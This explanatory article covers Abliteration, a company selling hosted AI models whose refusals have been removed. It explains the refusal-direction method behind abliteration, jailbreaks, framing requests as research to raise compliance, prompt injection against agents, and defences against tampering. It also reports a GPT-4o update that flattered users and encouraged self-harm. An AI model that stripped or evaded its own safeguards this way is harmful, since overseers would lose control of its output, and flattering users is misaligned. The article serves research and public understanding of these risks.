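# Abliteration's Cheaper "Unrestricted" AI Model of October 2026

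## What an AI model without refusals is

On 23 October 2026 Abliteration, a company in Palo Alto, California, launched Abliterated Large Flash, a cheaper AI model altered so that it rarely declines a request. The company is named after abliteration, a technique for editing a finished model so that it largely stops refusing. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, written for the technology site Gizmodo, Wright (2026) called it the worst possible time for such a launch because researchers had that week disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites.

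### Weights, tokens and hosts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly calculating which piece of text should come next. These pieces, called tokens, are each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the million tokens. Each calculation depends on the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that turn inputs into outputs. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A large model has many weights, up to 2.8 trillion in one recent case, and training adjusts them automatically.

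The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), and the developer can change, restrict or withdraw it. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, though people often call their models "open source".

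A hosted model can still be open-weight. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home machine has, so many users rent access from a company that runs them. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a catalogue entry for one Chinese open-weight model, lists at least eight sellers, with starting prices between about 10 and 30 US cents per million tokens. Abliteration also hosts open-weight models, but it edits the weights before offering the models to customers.

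Publishing a model's weights has real benefits. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own premises and keep its data there, researchers can study the model's internal workings, and speakers of smaller languages can adapt it to their needs. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

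### The layers of safeguards

After a model has learned language and facts from a large amount of text, its developer trains it further to refuse requests the developer considers harmful. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes it.

The other safeguards are outside the model. In a post on its closed model Claude Fable 5, the AI company Anthropic lists three of them alongside safety training: classifiers, access controls and monitoring after the fact. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Access controls include know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity before providing service. Monitoring means keeping records of use and checking them for signs of abuse.

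Developers stack these layers because each one fails some of the time. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks by members of the public on leading models. The layers also block some harmless work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to stop some requests that it would prefer to allow, and calls this band of requests a safety margin.

Cybersecurity is a hard case because so much of it is dual use, meaning that the same skill serves defence and attack. Anthropic sorts security requests into four classes. The prohibited class includes ransomware and other malware, while the benign class includes fixing known flaws and analysing logs. Low-risk dual use includes finding weaknesses that other tools already find. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow),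 and is also the daily work of red teams, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. A model cannot determine that from the text of a request, since anyone can claim to have permission, but a provider that checks its customers has some evidence.

The table shows what becomes of each layer when somebody other than the developer runs the weights.

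| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted abliterated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In place | In place until someone removes them | Largely gone |
| Classifiers | Developer runs them | Only if the user installs them | Host can add them |
| Customer checks | Developer can require them | None | Host can require them |
| Monitoring | Developer can do it | None | Host can do it |
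| Withdrawal | Developer can withdraw the model | Copies stay in circulation | Host can end the service, but the base model's weights stay public |

A developer may publish a classifier together with the weights, but Casper and colleagues say a user can trivially switch it off. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use back to a person.

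A host, by contrast, can put back everything in the table except the refusals. Hadley (2026) argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that companies which run models for others are particularly well placed to check customers who use stripped models at scale. Each company decides whether to do so. Abliteration sells a rule layer called the Policy Gateway. According to *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the customer writes the rules, and the software allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. The company's documentation page *What is abliteration* states, "Governance is opt-in." That suits a business that wants to control what its own staff or users do with the model, but it does little about a customer who wants to misuse the model, because that customer has no reason to switch the rules on.

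### One request in three set-ups

Suppose researchers publish a flaw in some web software, and the administrator of a small firm's server asks an AI model whether the server is affected. The easy check is to compare the installed version with the versions named in the public warning, but this can mislead, for instance if a setting disables the vulnerable feature. The more delicate check is to send the server an input that triggers the flaw. This is a small exploit, which is harmless when the owner runs it on their own machine, but running the same code against a stranger's server is the start of a break-in.

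**A closed model with all its layers.** Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, allows every user to get help with patching known issues, finding flaws in their own source code and sorting security alerts. The classifiers may interrupt "exploit validation", the delicate part of the request, so the administrator would probably learn whether the version is on the list and how to install the fix, but might not get the live test. A blocked request might still get an answer. When Fable 5 came out in June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pass blocked requests to a different model, Opus 4.8.

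The administrator can also apply for one of three tiers of access with looser blocking. Anthropic asks for proof of identity, a description of the security work and certain security controls. It normally requires permission to retain data so it can watch for misuse, and it aims to respond within seven business days. If attackers start using the flaw within hours, approval is much more useful to someone who already has it. However, the administrator can install the fix without first proving that the server is vulnerable.

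**A downloaded model with its refusals intact.** The request never leaves the firm's own computers, which helps anyone reluctant to describe a weak server to an outside company. No classifier screens the request and there is no account to suspend, so the trained refusals are the only safeguard. Whether they trigger depends on the model and on the wording. Hadley reports a pilot test of 27 models with requests for help with terrorism. When the testers kept the technical content the same but changed the stated reason from an intent to harm to research, the share of requests that the models granted rose from 17 to 42 percent. Those requests were not about servers, but if refusals over security work depend on the stated reason in the same way, the model will help both an honest administrator who explains the situation and an intruder who tells the same story. Either of them can also rephrase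 and retry as often as they like.

**A hosted abliterated model** receives the request on the host's computers and will most likely answer all of it, including the live test. Abliteration advertises almost exactly this case on its page *Use Case · Cybersecurity*, which describes a defender who must reproduce a critical flaw in an isolated lab to check that a fix works. The page claims that safety-trained models refuse "the whole class" of such work. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic leaves a good part of it open to every user, but the claim is accurate for the step the administrator most wants.

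The altered model does not hold back when a request involves someone else's server, so any such check has to come from the host. According to *Uncensored LLM API Platform*, a page about an earlier model, Abliteration by default keeps no prompts or answers, only operational data such as token counts, times and error codes. With only that data, the company could tell someone investigating a break-in that an account had been active, but not what its holder had asked.

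### Untrained, talked round or altered

People use the word "unrestricted" for models that have come to answer freely in quite different ways.

Some models refuse little because their developers trained them that way. Hadley cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators used the version Moonshot itself served, with its safety training intact, and its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

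A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses users who make the same request plainly. Both open-weight and closed models can be jailbroken, but the provider of a closed model can add safeguards when a jailbreak is found. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that stops it in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

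Abliteration changes a model's weights, so it affects every prompt from every user, with no special wording needed. The developer of the base model (the original that was altered) cannot reverse the change in copies that others hold. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can also remove refusals and is just as lasting, but it can teach the model something new as well.

Press coverage sometimes confuses removing a model's refusals with training it. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, from September 2026, calls Abliteration's models "intentionally trained" to handle questionable tasks, then explains that the company found and removed the refusal mechanism in a model built by the Chinese developer Z.ai. The second description is correct. Z.ai trained the model, and the model's abilities come from that training.

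### The base model sets the limit

Removing refusals adds no knowledge or skill. An abliterated model may write an exploit that its base model would have refused to write, but only if the base model was able to write it. According to Hadley, capability limits how much a model can help, and guardrails determine how much of that help it gives. Kimi K3 readily attempted exploits, but in a simulated 32-step attack it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems averaged 28.5. Removing its remaining refusals would not supply the missing skill, but a stronger base model would. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the limit on what an abliterated model can do rises with each new release.

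Abliteration says the base model's reasoning and coding strength "carry over unchanged", but there is evidence that removing refusals can change other behaviour. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared original and abliterated models from two families on a decision task that gave them nothing to refuse, and the originals made 10,800 decisions without refusing. The altered versions leaned towards optimism, gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, although the same editor had used the same method on both. Fafuła did not test security work, but hedging less would be a drawback in a model asked whether a server is safe.

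How much harm the missing refusals can do also depends on what people could do without the model. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a tool compared with the alternatives. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had induced a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it, the answer would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same answer from the same model would not help an attacker today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

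## How removing refusals became common, 2024 to mid-2026

### The direction behind refusal

Before abliteration, people could already remove refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered models, mentions a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. In June 2024, researchers reported a cheaper method based on a discovery about where refusal comes from.

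*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. As a model works through a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. If there is a direction for humour, for instance, the point lies further along it when the text is funny. In each model, the researchers found one direction on which refusal largely depended. Harmful requests moved the model's activity much further along it than harmless ones did.

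They checked this in two ways. When they suppressed the direction, models that normally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that it could not help and that yoga could be dangerous. The tests show that the models needed this direction to refuse and that it was enough to make them refuse.

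This explains why an editor can remove refusal and leave the knowledge. A model's knowledge of chemistry, languages or programming involves weights throughout the model, whereas the later refusal training adds something more like a switch between that knowledge and the model's output. Disabling the switch leaves nearly everything else unchanged. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises later research which found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and can still identify a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. If the same holds for abliteration, an abliterated model may still identify a request as harmful while complying with it.

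Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, both rightly and wrongly. Researchers still disagree about the geometry, but none of this work suggests that refusal is spread through everything a model knows.

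Arditi and colleagues reported that their method could alter a model with 70 billion weights for less than five dollars' worth of computing. They judged that it lowered the bar for misuse only marginally, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals, and that it did not substantially change the risks of publishing weights. This was a fair assessment of what was possible in 2024, but it was less useful for predicting how many people would remove refusals once doing so became cheap and easy.

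### From hundreds of models to thousands

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News. NPR also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber models that lost their safeguards in any other way.

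Automated tools account for part of the growth. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to require a senior data scientist, but now anyone with a laptop that costs about $400 can do it. Most users don't need to remove them themselves, because they can download a model that somebody else has altered.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives the most detailed count: 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. It searched for terms that signal the removal of safeguards, then filtered out image generators and other unrelated programs. The count is larger than NPR's later one because it includes fine-tuned and merged models and because the search used some loose terms, such as "roleplay". More than half of the repositories contained files in a format made for home computers,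 and many such repositories hold repackaged copies of a model that is also available elsewhere.

The repositories had about 43.1 million recorded downloads between them, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular unaltered model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it daily, while a company that downloads it once can serve thousands of customers. Five accounts were responsible for 61 percent of the downloads and twenty accounts for 86 percent. Most of these accounts seemed to belong to individuals or small teams.

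The most common size for altered models in 2025 was about 8 billion weights. A model that size could run on a gaming computer with a good graphics card, but it was less capable than larger models.

The study also tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones on requests for help with things such as election disinformation, fraud and violence, and used another AI model to grade the answers. The altered models complied with 74.1 percent of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 18.8 percent. Size made no consistent difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied more often than much larger ones. For requests classed as harmful instructions, compliance went from almost nothing to more than 75 percent. The test did not include the originals of most of the altered models, so the gap is only a rough measure of what alteration does to any one model, but it is too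 wide to be an accident of the selection.

Much less is known about how people use these models, since a model running on a private computer sends no usage data to anyone. NPR's examples are anecdotes. Several people said on social media that they had made pornography with abliterated models. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Schwartz and an NCITE researcher also described legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The developer of one of the automated tools objected to "this very small set of entities" deciding what AI models may answer.

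### What the alteration costs

Sellers and makers of abliterated models usually say that the alteration leaves ability intact, and for general knowledge this is mostly true. The usual measure is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Arditi and colleagues reported scores for the largest model in each of five families, and the altered versions scored between 1.4 points lower and 0.1 points higher than the originals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 0.7 to 1.6 points in three small models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports results for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The largest loss was 2.1 points, and four models scored slightly higher after the alteration. This test used 1,000 questions, so changes of about a point could be due to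 chance.

Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer falsely. All five of the large models in the 2024 study scored lower on it after the alteration, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its subjects, which include conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to those that models refuse to discuss.

Abliteration also seldom removes every refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues put 550 harmful questions to their three models, which refused 93 to 100 percent of them before alteration and 14 to 21 percent afterward. Arditi and colleagues' results varied more widely. With the developers' standing instructions in place, altered Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent of 159 harmful requests, but altered Llama 2 models complied with only 4 to 23 percent. Without those instructions, which anyone running the weights can leave out, the altered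 Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80 percent.

Newer models have not become reliably harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 972 harmful requests. After editing, the newer model kept between 26 percentage points fewer refusals and 37 points more than the older one, depending on the pair and the kind of edit.

Some alterations damage the model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a fairly small increase in errors among altered models compared with unaltered ones, which its author attributes to instability caused by the alteration. The worst figure comes from fine-tuning, which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, used to make a model with 8 billion weights as compliant as possible without regard to anything else. Its score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model looks very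 dangerous on a test that counts only refusals and harmful-sounding answers, but it has lost much of the ability that would make its answers useful.

Faults can also come from careless packaging. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* had to discard a run of one altered model because the model's publisher had shipped it with an outdated file that garbled the instructions. After correcting this, the paper found that both altered models still followed instructions about as well as their originals. A user who downloads a stranger's altered model and finds it stupid may be seeing either kind of fault, and has no easy way to tell which.

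A general exam is the wrong test for security work. Young cites a study in which an edit of this kind raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The small gain on the security task is what one would expect if the base model's ability sets the limit.

### A test with requests from would-be terrorists

A model's willingness to comply is easier to measure than harm. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of technology, reported the pilot run of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tried to measure both. In this test, mentioned earlier, models complied more when the user claimed to be doing research.

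The organisation drew up a list of 152 ways in which terrorists might misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and 4 closed. The testers sent each request once, as plain text, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. They used no jailbreaks and did not ask again after a refusal. Each request came in three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. To measure uplift, they ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added.

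Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful uplift. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway, so a count of warnings would make them look safer than they are. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as planning and avoiding detection. The organisation thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

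Two of the 27 models were altered versions that third parties had published, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. These figures are weak evidence of how much uplift altered models give, because two models are a small sample and a compliant answer can still be wrong or useless. If every model answered the same number of requests, the two produced only about 7 percent of the answers, so at least a quarter of all answers both gave meaningful uplift and came from unaltered models.

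Removing refusals adds less danger than it would if the refusals worked well, because a patient person can already get a good deal out of an ordinary model. But the unaltered models still refused most requests, including most about explosives, and an altered model removes that obstacle for people without patience or skill. The results probably underestimate what people can get from unaltered models, since real users rephrase and try again.

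### Making refusal harder to remove

Tech Against Terrorism said it knew of no major open-weight model whose developer had published an attempt to strip the model's safeguards. Most of the published work on defences described below comes from researchers outside the large model developers, and most of it uses small models.

One idea is to spread refusal through the model so that no single edit can remove it. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are so alike, usually little more than a short apology. They trained three models on longer refusals that each combined a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical reason. They then abliterated both these models and their ordinary versions.

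| Model | Refusals after abliteration, ordinary version | Refusals after abliteration, longer-refusal version | MMLU after abliteration, ordinary version | MMLU after abliteration, longer-refusal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 21% | 93% | 46.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 15% | 91% | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 14% | 97% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

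The longer refusals largely survived, and in two of the three models the attack also did more damage to general ability. Both results help a defender, since an attacker who has to break the model to remove its refusals gains little. But the study tried only one kind of attack, and an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. Another defence plants a false signal for the attacker to remove in place of the real one. In one experiment that Young cites, it cut an attack's success rate from 88.7 to 18 percent. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that the rate rose back to 65 percent once attackers adapted.

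By the count of Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, every earlier defence against abliteration had been tested against at most one attack of that type. Earlier tests also usually scored only how harmful the answers were, so a model that produced gibberish passed as safe. They compared seven defences, including their own, under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and measured whether the answers still made sense. Their own defence trains the model to keep refusing while making harmful and harmless requests look less different along the refusal direction, which leaves an attacker less of a difference to exploit. It had the best average score on all eight models. However, the same researchers designed both the defence and the comparison, and they left out fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat.

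Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep later fine-tuning from easily undoing a model's safeguards, often by simulating such attacks in advance. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, eight of them forms of fine-tuning and none of them abliteration. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on the harder version of MMLU. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and all 21 scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

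The extra defences on five of the 21 models achieved little. The most effective one lowered the worst result by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model scored about 18 percent on the knowledge test, against 45 percent for the undefended one. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers. In further tests, some defences held up against a much weaker attack that used little training and a small share of harmful examples. They might therefore protect against accidents, such as a company weakening a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on its own harmless documents, but someone trying to remove the safeguards could use a stronger attack.

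Resistance to fine-tuning does not protect a model from abliteration either. Young cites a test on one model in which abliteration succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time despite defences against fine-tuning, compared with 99 percent without them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes more generally that a safeguard remains vulnerable if it protects refusal but leaves the harmful knowledge in the model.

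Two kinds of defence are based on that conclusion. *Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed, and trains the model to give false answers on dangerous subjects once refusals are removed. This might frustrate a criminal, but an honest security tester who used the altered model would get the same false answers, perhaps without noticing. The other approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

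### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. A simple program first flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In the fuller version of the filter, a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents and selected which to discard. This step used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 9 percent of documents in the main training stage, including some harmless ones.

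The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the removed subjects but did about as well as before on everything else the researchers measured. On open-ended questions about those subjects, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened those earlier defences but made no difference to the filtered models.

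Abliteration does little to help an attacker with a filtered model, because the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer. The attacker has to teach it the subject, which requires good training material. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fairly harmless set of biology texts and questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000. They think the shortage of such material would hold attackers back more than the cost of computing.

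The method has a serious gap, however, because a filtered model given a passage containing the answer used the passage about as readily as any other model would. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The experiments also used models that were small and weak by the standards of their time, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology, which are very different from the practical work of making a weapon.

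O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, and fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any text. The details of how to make a virus more transmissible fit the first description. They appear in a limited number of specialised papers, and a model trained without those papers can still write emails, translate contracts and explain photosynthesis.

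Filtering dangerous material out of training data works poorly for hacking. To write an exploit, a model has to read code, find where it fails to do what its author intended, write a program that takes advantage of the mistake, and correct that program when it does not work. Programmers do nearly all of this every day when they fix bugs. A developer could remove hacking manuals and finished exploits from the training data, but the model would still learn the underlying skill unless the developer also removed ordinary code, and few people would want the resulting model. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as its example of this conflict between safety and usefulness.

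Some researchers are looking for a way around the conflict. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could filter out dual-use material and later train it back into a separate version at reasonable cost, while the same retraining would be expensive for an outsider. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine a subject to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can keep the full version and publish one without that part. In principle, a company could then offer the full version only to customers it had checked. So far the method has removed knowledge of Spanish and of Wikipedia's biology articles from small models. Programming would be much harder to confine, since the public version would need most of it too.

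The gap that O'Brien and colleagues found is also wider for hacking than for biology. They did not test hacking, but the parallel is close. When somebody discloses a new software flaw, the public warning is not in any existing model's training data, so a filter could not have removed it. The user pastes in the warning and perhaps the repaired code, and the model works from those.

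## The company and its first large model, to September 2026

### Why customers wanted fewer refusals

A developer that cannot keep hacking skill out of a model has to control how people use it, and those controls also hinder honest customers. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused requests about cybersecurity and biology, including some that Gizmodo describes as "totally benign".

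Complaints like these are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95 percent of blocked requests are harmless. The developer can loosen the classifier, but then more harmful requests get through, and Anthropic chose to block too much instead.

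Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens blocking for approved security professionals. Its conditions suit an established security team but are much harder for a security student to meet, since the student may have no employer or authorised project to describe. A consultant whose contract forbids sharing a client's data may be unable to let Anthropic retain it. The programme covers only security work, so it doesn't help a biologist whose question is blocked.

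Data retention was a separate grievance. The cloud company DigitalOcean, which resells access to other companies' models, tells its customers that anyone using Fable 5 or its two successors must let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days for safety reviews. The rule applies even to people who never ask about security. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to having nothing kept, and that it could lose business if rivals did not follow. OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero retention.

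### A business built on other models' refusals

Abliteration was founded in 2025. It offers a model that seldom refuses requests, and it does not store prompts. One of its co-founders uses only the name Devon in public. As of September 2026, the company had taken no venture capital. The copyright notice on *Policy Gateway Integration*, a page of its technical documentation, names Social Keyboard, Inc., presumably the legal entity behind the brand.

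By January 2026 the company was presenting its service on Product Hunt, a site where makers of new software look for early users. At that time its website advertised a model with no content restrictions. By September its home page, titled *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, had the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned."

The product had changed less than the slogan, so the new wording is weak evidence that the company had grown more cautious. Abliteration already offered the Policy Gateway, its optional rule layer, in January. The Product Hunt post asked developers what would make them trust such a gateway. In September the model still came without the rules unless a customer added them. The new wording suits large organisations better, because they have lawyers and auditors to satisfy and would find it hard to defend buying a model advertised as having no restrictions.

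The September home page is aimed at "high-risk industries". Its listed intended users include red teams, machine-learning researchers, defence and government contractors, and trust and safety teams, who deal with harmful content on online platforms. A trust and safety team might have a legitimate use for unpleasant text. For example, it needs many examples of harassment to train a classifier that detects harassment, and a model that refuses to write them can't supply them.

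Abliteration sells a tool for producing such training data in bulk. The sample job on its home page is 10,000 customer-service conversations about refunds and billing, which any mainstream model would also write. In the accompanying text, the company also offers examples for training classifiers and unusual cases that other models decline to produce, which is a stronger reason to use the tool.

The service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so developers can switch to it by changing the address their software contacts, the access key and the model name. *Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*, a sales page from June, suggests opening a free account, running the prompts that fail elsewhere and paying only if they work. A firm could also keep its usual provider and send Abliteration only the requests that the provider blocks.

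According to the company, one of the first areas of strong demand was testing AI agents at banks and other large organisations. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as looking up an account or starting a payment. A customer, or a hostile instruction hidden in a document the agent reads, could cause it to take an action it should not. Testers therefore use another model to write large numbers of manipulative messages, then see which ones succeed. If that model refuses to write the nastier messages, the test leaves them out and the agent looks safer than it is.

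### The August model

The company's flagship, abliterated-model-large-v2, is an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released earlier in August. Accounts of the launch give either 29 or 31 August, but 31 August is better supported. Gizmodo says the model came out on a Monday, which was 31 August, and links to the company's announcement on X. The announcement's post number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to the same day.

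Abliteration promoted the model for offensive security work, red teaming and agent testing. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) also lists malware analysis as an intended use. It reports that closed models such as GPT-5.5 scored higher on some tests in the company's own comparison, so a customer who chose the altered model for those tasks got fewer refusals but a less capable model.

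Customers cannot download the altered weights. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that other people had already published abliterated versions of GLM-5.3, that the original model's licence allows commercial reuse, and that Abliteration was not the first company to sell access to abliterated models. Abliteration mainly sells the convenience of hosting. Pixel Magazine observes that this convenience also makes access easier for people with worse intentions.

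Because the company keeps the weights private, outsiders can send the model requests and study the answers, but they cannot compare its weights with Z.ai's to see what the company changed, or confirm the company's statement that it did the abliteration itself. A careful buyer would want to know, since a poor alteration can damage a model in ways that a few trial prompts won't reveal.

In spring 2026, Abliteration charged about $5 per million tokens, counting both input and output. A short question and answer totalling 1,000 tokens would cost half a cent. Automated work costs far more because an agent usually resends its task history at each step. If that history averages 50,000 tokens over 40 steps, the agent uses 2 million tokens and the job costs $10. The price therefore matters much more to a security team running hundreds of such jobs than to someone asking a few questions.

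*Zero Retention*, a company page from June, says that Abliteration processes prompts in memory, never writes them to disk or logs, and doesn't use them for training or share them with third parties. This is an advantage for testers handling details of a client's weak points, because a company that stores no prompts cannot leak them later.

However, a host can delete prompts and still screen them. According to DigitalOcean's page, Anthropic deletes prompts and answers from its other models after use, with exceptions for legal duties and malicious use, and may run classifiers on them to detect violations. Abliteration could likewise check each request in memory, block the worst and close the accounts of people who kept sending them. Its privacy promise rules out reviewing requests later, but doesn't require the company to answer all of them.

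An Abliteration spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. The models cannot produce images or video. The two refused subjects qualify the claim in *What is abliteration* that the basic service is "unrestricted". They also show that Abliteration is willing to set some limits for all its customers, whatever rules customers choose for themselves. The disagreement is therefore over which subjects the company should refuse for everyone. In September, its list of exceptions did not include malware or dangerous biology.

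### How the Policy Gateway works

Outside those two exceptions, Abliteration lets its customers set the limits. A customer that wants limits buys the Policy Gateway and writes a policy, which consists mainly of lists, including one of permitted topics and one of forbidden topics. The customer can also select standard categories of harmful content, such as harassment or violence, and decide what happens when a request matches one.

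*Policy Gateway Integration* sets out a fixed order for handling each request:

1. The gateway reads which policy applies, along with any labels for the user and the project.
2. It compares the request with the lists of topics. If the customer has made a list of permitted topics and the request matches none of them, the gateway refuses it.
3. It checks the request against the harmful categories the customer selected.
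4. If something has matched, it takes the action the customer chose in advance.
5. It removes sensitive details from the answer, if the customer has switched this on.
6. It records the decision, with a code for the reason.

The home page and a product page called *Policy Gateway* give an example of each outcome.

| Outcome | Example request | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Code demonstrating a known flaw, "for our red team" | Passes it on under a rule for authorised security work |
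| Refused | Help with harassing a co-worker | Blocks it under a harassment rule |
| Rewritten | An angry threat to sue over a refund | Softens the tone and keeps the meaning |
| Redacted | A summary of a patient's chart | Masks the patient's health information |
| Escalated | Help with getting around account security | Sends it to a human specialist |

The company's pages differ on when redaction happens. In the home page's example, the gateway masks the patient's information before the request reaches the model, but the integration guide describes redacting the answer. A hospital would need to know which is correct, because if only the answer is redacted, the model receives the private information.

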